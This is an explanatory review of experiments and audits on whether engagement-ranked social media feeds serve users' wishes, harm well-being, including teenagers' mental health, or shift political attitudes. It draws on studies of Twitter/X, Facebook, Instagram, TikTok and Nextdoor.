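Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which recorded the first ten posts in each participant's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed, to represent the reverse-chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, in random order. They could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 usable surveys.

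Participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each post's author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If the post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. They answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The reverse-chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a participant chose to follow, without predicting engagement. If her ranked feed is angrier, her choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference. But she may prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them. Asking whether she wants to see the posts tests this possibility, because if the ranker selected posts she would have picked herself, she should say yes more often to its posts than to those in the chronological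 feed.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread among participants' average answers about the reverse-chronological feed. If those averages follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 SD on anger means a typical participant's ranked feed was angrier than about 68 percent of participants' reverse-chronological feeds.

| Ranked feed compared with reverse-chronological feed | All posts | Political posts only |
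|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, participants liked the ranked feed only slightly better than a list of the newest posts, even though the ranker had a detailed record of their behaviour. On political posts, the ranker did worse than the list. In Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Those experiments and the survey involved different people, but together they suggest that the ranker was better at holding users' attention than at finding posts they wanted.

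On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds, so the posts that appeared in only one feed differ by about 30 percent more than the table shows. The researchers gave non-political posts a score of zero for partisanship and hostility, so a feed could score higher on both by including more political posts, even if those posts were no more partisan or hostile.

The ranked feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, more anxious and sadder. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make people happier and reduce the other three emotions, because companies test their rankers for whether users come back.

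### A feed built from the answers

The researchers also built a third feed from the survey answers. They scored each of the roughly 20 posts a participant had rated as 1 for a yes, 0 for indifferent and -1 for a no, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Its posts were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

Its drawback is that it achieved much of this by leaving out people the participant disagreed with. The fall in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts from the other side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

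Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where the ranker favoured friends of the user's own race more than users said they wanted. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, asking them to reflect before they answer won't remove this preference.

The drawback may be avoidable. Participants could give only three possible answers about each post, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show participants more of their own side. There were also only about 20 posts to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker, so there may often have been no polite post from the other side to show. On the other hand, this feed used people's actual answers about each post, while a real platform would have to predict them from the few surveys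 that people fill in.

### How far the Twitter result extends

The audit covers Twitter in early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. X has since cut the weight of replies relative to likes. About 77 percent of participants leaned left, so the result for political posts mostly reflects how left-leaning users felt about what Twitter showed them.

Participants also rated posts in a single sitting, so the audit didn't measure how a feed affects them over months. Over time, a ranker influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post. It therefore also influences the reverse-chronological feed, so the audit may understate the ranker's total effect.

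Defenders of engagement-based ranking already distrust surveys, and they can add that these participants had to judge how angry and hostile each post was, which they probably don't do when scrolling. Critics would reply that this is the kind of reflection they mean when they argue that people's preferences are inconsistent.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the worry about age, since it uses feeds collected from 715 American X users in autumn 2024. It covers only posts from accounts the users followed. This improves on the earlier audit, where strangers' posts in the ranked feed may account for some of the difference. An AI model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers compared these with the values users said they held.

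Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but the values that made a post more likely to reach the For You feed correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, perhaps to argue. If so, a ranker that gives replies a high weight would show people more of what they object to. This fits Nikita Bier's account of ragebait on X, but the study's evidence is weak, because only about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies it recorded were replies. Values are also a rough guide to what someone wants to read,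 since a person who values caring most may still want the football scores.

### Hiding toxic posts

Unlike those two studies, the experiment in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) changed what people saw, by hiding a kind of post that many people say they dislike. In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them, and it did so for six weeks. It scored each text with a model that estimates what share of people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to put people off a discussion. It hid everything that scored above 0.3.

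This removed about 7 percent of what the sites would have shown and lowered the average toxicity score by 73 percent. Other posts moved up to fill the gaps. The recruitment material didn't mention toxicity.

People used the cleaner feeds less. An index of engagement, which combined time, clicks, reactions and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2 percent, and Facebook showed 27 percent fewer advertisements. Time on Twitter didn't change detectably. Participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. (The drop in the overall index is less certain than the drop on Facebook. With a different standard method of calculating the margin of error, it is significant only at the 10 percent level.)

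A defender could argue that people went elsewhere because the filter made the feeds worse. To test whether engagement and benefit go together, the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 Americans, who practised transcribing posts for a possible paid job. One group transcribed a post expressing hatred of Black people, and another transcribed the same sentence with "Mondays" as the target. A third group transcribed a criticism containing a swear word, and a fourth transcribed a polite version. Participants could click to read the comments, but earned nothing for doing so. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 posts.

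The hateful post increased the share of people who clicked by 9.4 percentage points, against an overall average of about 35 percent. Yet people who had seen it asked for 62 cents more to do the job, against an average of $13.61, and found the practice posts less entertaining. A ranker that counted clicks would therefore promote a post that people apparently needed extra money to put up with. By contrast, people found the swearing more entertaining than the polite version, asked for about the same payment, and clicked only slightly more, a difference that could be due to chance.

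The extra 62 cents is weak evidence because it is no longer statistically significant when either the pilot participants or those who failed any of the comprehension checks are excluded. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, keeping the findings on engagement in the abstract but leaving out any mention of users' welfare. In the browser experiment, a final survey found no detectable effect on well-being or on what people would pay to keep the extension, but only about half the participants answered it.

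The drop in engagement may also depend on the platform. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials with 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, where people talk to their neighbours under their real names. The second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent, with no significant change in how often people visited or how much they read and posted. Nextdoor may have had less to remove, since members in the first trial saw about two reported offensive comments a month among more than 300. The second trial also used a stricter threshold of 0.7, so it left up many posts that the browser extension would have hidden.

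Removing toxic posts doesn't necessarily make people better off either. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 people, in which hiding such posts for six weeks increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Participants also became lonelier, possibly because the filter hid some of what people they knew were arguing about. Someone might say she doesn't want to see a nasty post from her cousin but still feel left out if it's hidden.

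### Pressing "Not Interested"

Users can also tell a feed directly what they don't want. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button with fake accounts on simulated Android phones. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, with three stages of 200 videos in each run.

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. By the end, the topic had made up 38 to 45 percent of the feed, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for accounts that skipped everything.
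2. The researchers copied the account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying the messages that the app had sent to TikTok. Some copies then skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and marked each one "Not Interested".
3. Half the accounts continued as before, and half went back to watching the topic.

Because the copies start with the same history, later differences between their feeds should come mainly from the signals they send.

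A preliminary test measured how each signal affected the amount of cooking content in the feed. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the figure for an account with no interests. The button's advantage was less consistent in the main experiment.

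| Topic | "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Returned" means that an account that resumed watching the topic saw significantly more of it than one that kept rejecting it. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, published by the researchers' university, reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. But the accounts in the experiment had also started watching those topics again, so the experiment doesn't show that requests stop working on their own.

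The experiment shows that new viewing can override 200 videos' worth of explicit feedback, although this happened in only five of the 15 runs. This is a fault if the person has merely given in to temptation, but not if she has changed her mind, and her viewing record doesn't show which happened. A button that let her choose to see less of a topic either today or for good would help distinguish the two.

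The button seems to work better than many users report, but people who use it occasionally may benefit less than the fake accounts, which pressed it on every relevant video. It is also hard to find, since users have to hold a finger on the video or open the Share menu. The fake accounts had only one interest each, whereas a real user who rejects cooking will probably watch something else, which would give TikTok another topic to show instead.

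### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of this research recorded both engagement and satisfaction for the same people over months on a live feed. The Twitter audit surveyed people about what they wanted but didn't record how they used the site, while the Nextdoor trials recorded a great deal of behaviour but not satisfaction. A platform could measure both by randomly assigning users to an engagement-based ranker, a ranker that predicts survey answers, or a reverse-chronological feed for several months. It would track engagement as usual and regularly ask a random sample of users about individual posts and whole sessions, paying them so that the answers don't come only from people who like surveys. At the end, everyone would try all three feeds and choose one for the following month.

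Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use them in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Those platforms could compare the answers with engagement without building new tools, but outsiders would have to trust the results unless the companies shared the data.

If people used the engagement-ranked feed more, rated it higher and then chose it, its critics would be mostly wrong about what users want. If they used it more but rated it lower and chose another feed, its defenders would be mostly wrong. If they rated it lower but chose it anyway, researchers would have to ask them why, because deliberately choosing to keep a feed is as much a stated preference as giving it a low rating.

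## Do engagement-ranked feeds harm well-being?

A feed can show people many posts they don't want without doing them lasting harm. Critics of social media often claim together that using it makes people worse off, that people use it more than they wish, and that engagement-based ranking is to blame. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, someone may regret an hour on Instagram that did her no harm, and a chronological feed of her friends' holiday photographs could make her miserable.

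### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Researchers study how social media affects its users by paying some of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Americans who deactivated Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, which academics and Meta researchers ran together before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for the first week. They asked both groups to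 quit for a time because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better simply because they have quit.

Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. The five extra weeks without Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training have an average effect of 0.27 SD. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 SD, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

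The estimate for Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, and less than half that for everyone else. The researchers hadn't planned this split, so the finding needs to be tested on new data. Heavier users didn't benefit detectably more than lighter ones, which is surprising if the harm comes from time spent on the app.

These results compare using each app with using whatever replaced it. People who left Instagram used their phones about as much as before because they moved to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps. Since TikTok's feed is also ranked for engagement, the experiment can't show how people who switched to it from Instagram would feel without any such feed.

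### Using more than one wants

Economists call a product addictive if using it today makes people use it more tomorrow (habit formation) and people plan to cut down but don't (self-control problems). Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both in a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

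One group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence of habit.

Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89 percent set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who expected to follow their own plans would have no reason to pay for it.

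The researchers fitted an economic model to these results to estimate how much people would use the apps if temptation had no influence. The response to the bonus shows how strongly people respond to a price, and the effect that remains afterwards shows how much habit carries over. The limits show how much less use people choose when they decide in advance.

Habit makes total overuse larger than the direct effect of temptation. In a hypothetical example, temptation adds 20 minutes to a person's daily use, and half of each week's excess carries over to the next week as habit. She exceeds her ideal by 20 minutes a day in the first week, 30 in the second and 35 in the third, approaching 40.

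The model attributes 31 percent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems and the habits that compound them. The amount was under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The estimate of 48 minutes is more than twice the time that the limits removed, so it depends heavily on the model. Habit accounts for some of the difference. Participants also underestimated their future use, which may have led them to set limits that were too loose. The experiment recruited through Facebook advertisements, but weighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. It also took place before short videos spread to most platforms.

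People can overuse social media this much and still benefit from it overall. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion. In the experiment, paying people to reduce their use improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly.

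This experiment comes closest to measuring what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Web browsers have no engagement-ranked feed, and the experiment didn't change any feeds. Notifications, autoplay and boredom could account for much of the 48 minutes.

### Staying because others stay

Researchers usually estimate what a platform is worth by asking people how much they would need to be paid to quit while everybody else stays. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American students that question, then asked how much they would want if their campus quit with them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

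| Average value that users put on four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If they quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| If other participants are also asked to quit, and some do | $39 | $37 |
| If all participants on campus quit together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative amounts mean that the average user would pay to have the app switched off for all participants, including themselves. Among users who wanted this, 40 percent of those on TikTok and 76 percent of those on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Students who didn't use the apps were willing to pay more than users were, which suggests that a popular app also harms people who avoid it.

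The students' other answers are less consistent with this. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app in the payment question, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent put a negative value on the app and 57 percent preferred a world without it. The payment question was about a month's break on one campus, while the other was about abolishing the app, and students may also have found one of the questions hard to answer.

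Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that people stay on a platform because they benefit from its existence. It also makes the deactivation studies harder to interpret, because their participants quit while their friends kept using the platform. If a whole campus quit together, students might gain more than those studies found.

Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings particularly support restricting features of apps and algorithms that make people afraid of being left out. But they didn't vary any such feature, and a student could feel the same fear if she saw posts from a party she wasn't at in a reverse-chronological feed.

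### Changing only the ranking

Social media may have harmed people before it had feeds to rank. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the differences in timing to estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues note that Facebook had no news feed then. It also had less than a hundredth of its present users.

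Two experiments have varied the ranking while people kept using the platform, and neither detected an effect on well-being. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American adults to X's ranked feed or its reverse-chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but neither turning it on nor turning it off significantly changed subjective well-being.

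*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 adults over six months. Four were meant to reduce political hostility, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The study found no effect on well-being, although people with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

If Gauthier and colleagues measured well-being about as precisely as the outcomes they report in detail, they could easily have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook altogether. For most of those outcomes, the margin of error was about 0.1 SD either way among people who turned the ranking on. For engagement among people who turned it off, it was about 0.06 SD. Stray and colleagues could detect smaller changes, since they found one of 0.027 SD in political hostility, but they altered feeds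 only on desktop computers, so participants who mostly scrolled on their phones kept nearly the same feed as before.

Ranking almost certainly changes how people feel while they are reading. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious about posts in the ranked feed, though also happier. These reactions may fade within minutes. Removing unpleasant posts may not improve people's mood over time. In a later experiment, hiding toxic posts for six weeks made participants more anxious and depressed.

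Trials lasting weeks or months can detect moderate changes in the average adult's mood. They are poorly suited to finding harm that builds up over years or affects only a small group. None of these experiments included anyone under 18, the group parents and legislators worry about most.

### What vulnerable teenagers see

Audits and company data show that recommenders can repeatedly show some teenagers disturbing material. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested Instagram using adult and teen accounts that showed an interest in getting thin. Many of the accounts Instagram recommended to them promoted anorexia or bulimia, with goal weights as low as 77 pounds. When the *Wall Street Journal*'s automated accounts lingered on TikTok videos about depression, TikTok often showed them many more.

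*Designing for Disorder* (2022), a report by the campaign group Fairplay, counted 90,000 Instagram accounts in a "pro-eating disorder bubble" with 20 million followers, and estimated that a third of the bubble was underage. Follower counts don't show how people found the accounts, and some may have searched for them or heard of them from friends. Instagram has since introduced Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings, but *Scary Feeds*, a test by the campaign group Accountable Tech, found that these protections don't always work as Meta promises.

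Fake accounts show what a recommender will show a user with a given interest, but not how many real teenagers get such a feed. Meta has better data from the 2023–24 school year, when its researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then examined a sample of what each had seen over three months. *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, reports the results.

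| Share of what teenagers saw | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Posts resembling eating-disorder content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All "mature", risky, cruel or distressing content | 27% | 13.6% |

Meta's researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether the posts made teenagers unhappy with their bodies or whether unhappy teenagers looked for the posts. A recommender that learns from how long users look at each post will tend to show more bodies to a girl who stares at them, whether she is curious or distressed. So even if she was distressed to begin with, the feed may still harm her by making it harder to think about something else.

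The researchers also found that Meta's screening tools missed 98.5 percent of the content they considered sensitive. The tools were designed to find violations of Instagram's rules. The researchers weren't greatly surprised, because Meta had only recently begun work on an algorithm to detect this kind of content. Meta said the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers.

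### What the companies found

Other internal research has become public through whistleblowers and lawsuits. In one Meta study across six countries, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body-image problems worse, while 22 percent said it helped. In another, 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites both as evidence that the product is unsafe. The sexual advances are a serious harm, but strangers could still send messages if the feed were reverse-chronological.

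Haidt and Rausch quote the line "our overall goal remains total teen time spent" from an internal Meta email, and a TikTok executive who said that children watch because the algorithm is so good and that they might lose sleep as a result. Lawyers suing the companies selected many of these passages. They are good evidence of what some employees aimed for or feared, but they don't measure harm to users.

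Meta ran its own deactivation experiment, Project Mercury, in 2020. According to school districts that are suing the company, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The districts allege that Meta then ended the research and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

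The complaint about the media narrative has some basis, because participants know whether they have quit and may have read that quitting is good for them. The larger 2020 experiment, whose control group also quit for a week, reduced this problem and still found that leaving Facebook slightly improved well-being. Its published results are stronger evidence than the extracts from Project Mercury, whose underlying documents are not public.

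### The dispute over teenagers

Most studies of adolescents and social media compare the mental health of heavier and lighter users. Psychologists disagree about whether the differences are large enough to matter and whether social media causes them.

Haidt and Rausch describe their chapter as the case for the prosecution. Haidt is a social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* argues for keeping children off social media. They cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for under an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, close to the ratio for sleeping less than seven hours a night. They also cite a meta-analysis in which each extra daily hour of use was associated with 13 percent higher odds of depression, which compounds to 84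 percent over five hours.

Sceptics often cite a different meta-analysis, in which Hancock and colleagues (2022) combined 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01, practically zero, between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch reply that this figure mixes depression and anxiety with measures such as social well-being. In the same meta-analysis, social media use had a correlation of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

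A correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression can correspond to a doubling of risk, even though it means that use accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression. Suppose that a quarter of girls are heavy users, and that 20 percent of them are depressed compared with 10 percent of the rest. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then 0.13. Sceptics who call such associations "too small to warrant policy change" therefore cannot infer this from the correlation alone. If heavy use caused the difference, it would account for a fifth of all the cases in this example.

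It is harder to establish whether heavy use causes depression. Depression may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, and a troubled home or poor sleep could contribute to both. Statistical controls may not solve the problem. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual methods to their own data, comparing different people and following the same people over time. The estimates differed unpredictably from the experimental results, and some had the wrong sign. Their participants were adults, but nobody has shown that the methods work better for adolescents. Unpredictable errors can hide a real harm or make one appear where none exists.

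Haidt and Rausch distinguish whether social media is safe today from whether it caused the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. They conclude that it is unsafe and was a substantial cause of the decline. The decline was widespread, with life satisfaction among 15-year-olds falling significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Experiments on individuals provide little evidence about its cause. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and the estimated benefit of leaving Instagram at that age is about 17 percent as large. Allcott and colleagues warn against interpreting this as the share of the increase that Instagram caused, because five weeks away from one app can't reproduce the effect of a whole generation adopting it.

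The two sides also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch argue that children would lose little by waiting until 16 if social media proved harmless, but that millions could become ill if it proved harmful and governments had done nothing. They set aside the benefits teenagers report because teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. But 74 percent of American teenagers say social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and some depend on it to meet people like themselves. A government deciding whether to keep teenagers off social media has to count the loss of these benefits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song consider it unclear whether no use is better for young people than unregulated use.

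### The experiment that outsiders can't run

A trial could isolate the effect of ranking by randomly giving some teenagers the usual feed and others a reverse-chronological one in the same app, with the same notifications, autoplay and safety filters. Because teenagers influence their friends, the researchers would do better to assign whole schools than individuals. They would follow everyone for a school year, measuring depression, anxiety and sleep and recording what each feed showed. Parents would have to consent, and the researchers would need a rule for ending the trial early if one group fared badly.

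A trial to test whether ranking harms teenagers' mental health would have to be large. If ranking worsened the mental health of one teenager in five by 0.15 SD and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.03 SD. A simple trial would need about 17,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Measuring their mental health beforehand would reduce that number, while assigning whole schools to each group instead of individual teenagers would increase it. Researchers could also recruit more teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies, because they would expect ranking to affect them most.

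Outside researchers can pay teenagers to quit an app, but quitting removes their friends' messages along with the ranking. Stray and colleagues could change feeds in a desktop browser but not in mobile apps, where teenagers do much of their scrolling. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help only because X let users choose a reverse-chronological feed. Recruitment is also difficult. Meta had to place invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million people to find the 19,857 Facebook users in the deactivation study.

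Platforms have the access and the number of users needed to run trials of feed ranking. A Shorenstein Center review of leaked Facebook research describes Project Daisy, an internal initiative to make like counts less visible on users' posts. For the 2020 deactivation study, Meta agreed that independent academics would have the final say over the analysis and text, and that it could not block publication. It could offer the same terms for a trial of how ranking affects teenagers.

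## Do engagement-ranked feeds change political attitudes?

The 2020 collaboration between Meta and outside academics also tested whether feed ranking affects political attitudes and behaviour. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to reverse-chronological ones. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. If ranking by engagement makes people more extreme or more hostile to the other side, three months without it might have undone some of the effect.

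Participants used both platforms much less, and they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers detected no change in how divided participants were over policy, in their political knowledge, or in their affective polarisation, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

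A feed can therefore show people quite different political content without measurably changing what they believe. Some later experiments on X did change attitudes, but the researchers altered the feed in different ways and measured different attitudes than in the Meta trial, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

### The conditions of the Meta trial

Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the collaboration, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) lists their possible reasons: a few months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for a long time, and people also get political information elsewhere.

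Critics later pointed out that Facebook's ranking was not normal during the trial, because Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues didn't take these changes into account. Courthouse News quotes one of the critics, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, as saying that the original paper makes the standard algorithm look "good at stopping misinformation, which is questionable".

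The objection mostly concerns what people saw. Untrustworthy posts may have been more common in the chronological feed partly because Facebook had temporarily made its ranked feed stricter. The change also weakens the result on attitudes, because for part of the trial the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. They could therefore have missed an effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking.

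### Switching the ranking on

Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of taking people off a ranked feed, but Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of moving people onto one. They did so in their seven-week experiment on X, which found no effect on well-being. When the experiment began in July 2023, 76 percent of the 4,965 participants were using the ranked feed and 24 percent the reverse-chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people to a feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and answer a second survey.

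The table shows the second survey's results for all four groups. Republican priorities are the issues that Republicans tend to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The row for Republican priorities gives an average score, and the other rows give the share of people.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
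| Shared Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on the ranking raised agreement with Republican priorities by 4.7 percentage points and moved opinion on Trump and Zelensky by slightly more. An index combining all the questions on policy and current news shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

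Switching to chronological order did not make people more like those who had used it throughout. It changed the index by only 0.02 SD, and in the same conservative direction as the original shift. The margin of error was about 0.04 SD either way, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as that shift.

Participants became more sceptical of the Trump investigations, but neither switch affected which party they identified with or their affective polarisation (how coldly they felt towards the other party). For people who turned the ranking on, the estimated effect on a combined measure of party identification and affective polarisation was −0.004 SD, plus or minus about 0.04. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), published by the University of St. Gallen, one researcher's university, suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to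 change than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

The main result comes from only 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, so the true effect on priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points. These people had deliberately turned down X's default feed. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to have been to college, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the results held. But people who want to control their own feed may also react differently when they give up that control, and reweighting can't correct for that unmeasured trait.

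Democrats made up 46 percent of the sample, but their views hardly changed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the effect, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why switching it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. Suppose Ana switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one. X shows her a post about crime by a conservative activist she had never heard of, and she follows him. When she switches back, his posts stay in her feed because she still follows him.

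The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. The ranked feed had 20 percent more conservative posts, 3 percent more liberal posts and 27 percent more posts by political activists than the other feed, but 58 percent fewer posts by news organisations.

The researchers also obtained lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Switching the ranking on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts. Switching it off didn't significantly change which kinds of account people followed.

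Finally, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on than in those of people who never had. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from the 599 participants who ran the extension a second time, only some of whom had started on the chronological feed.

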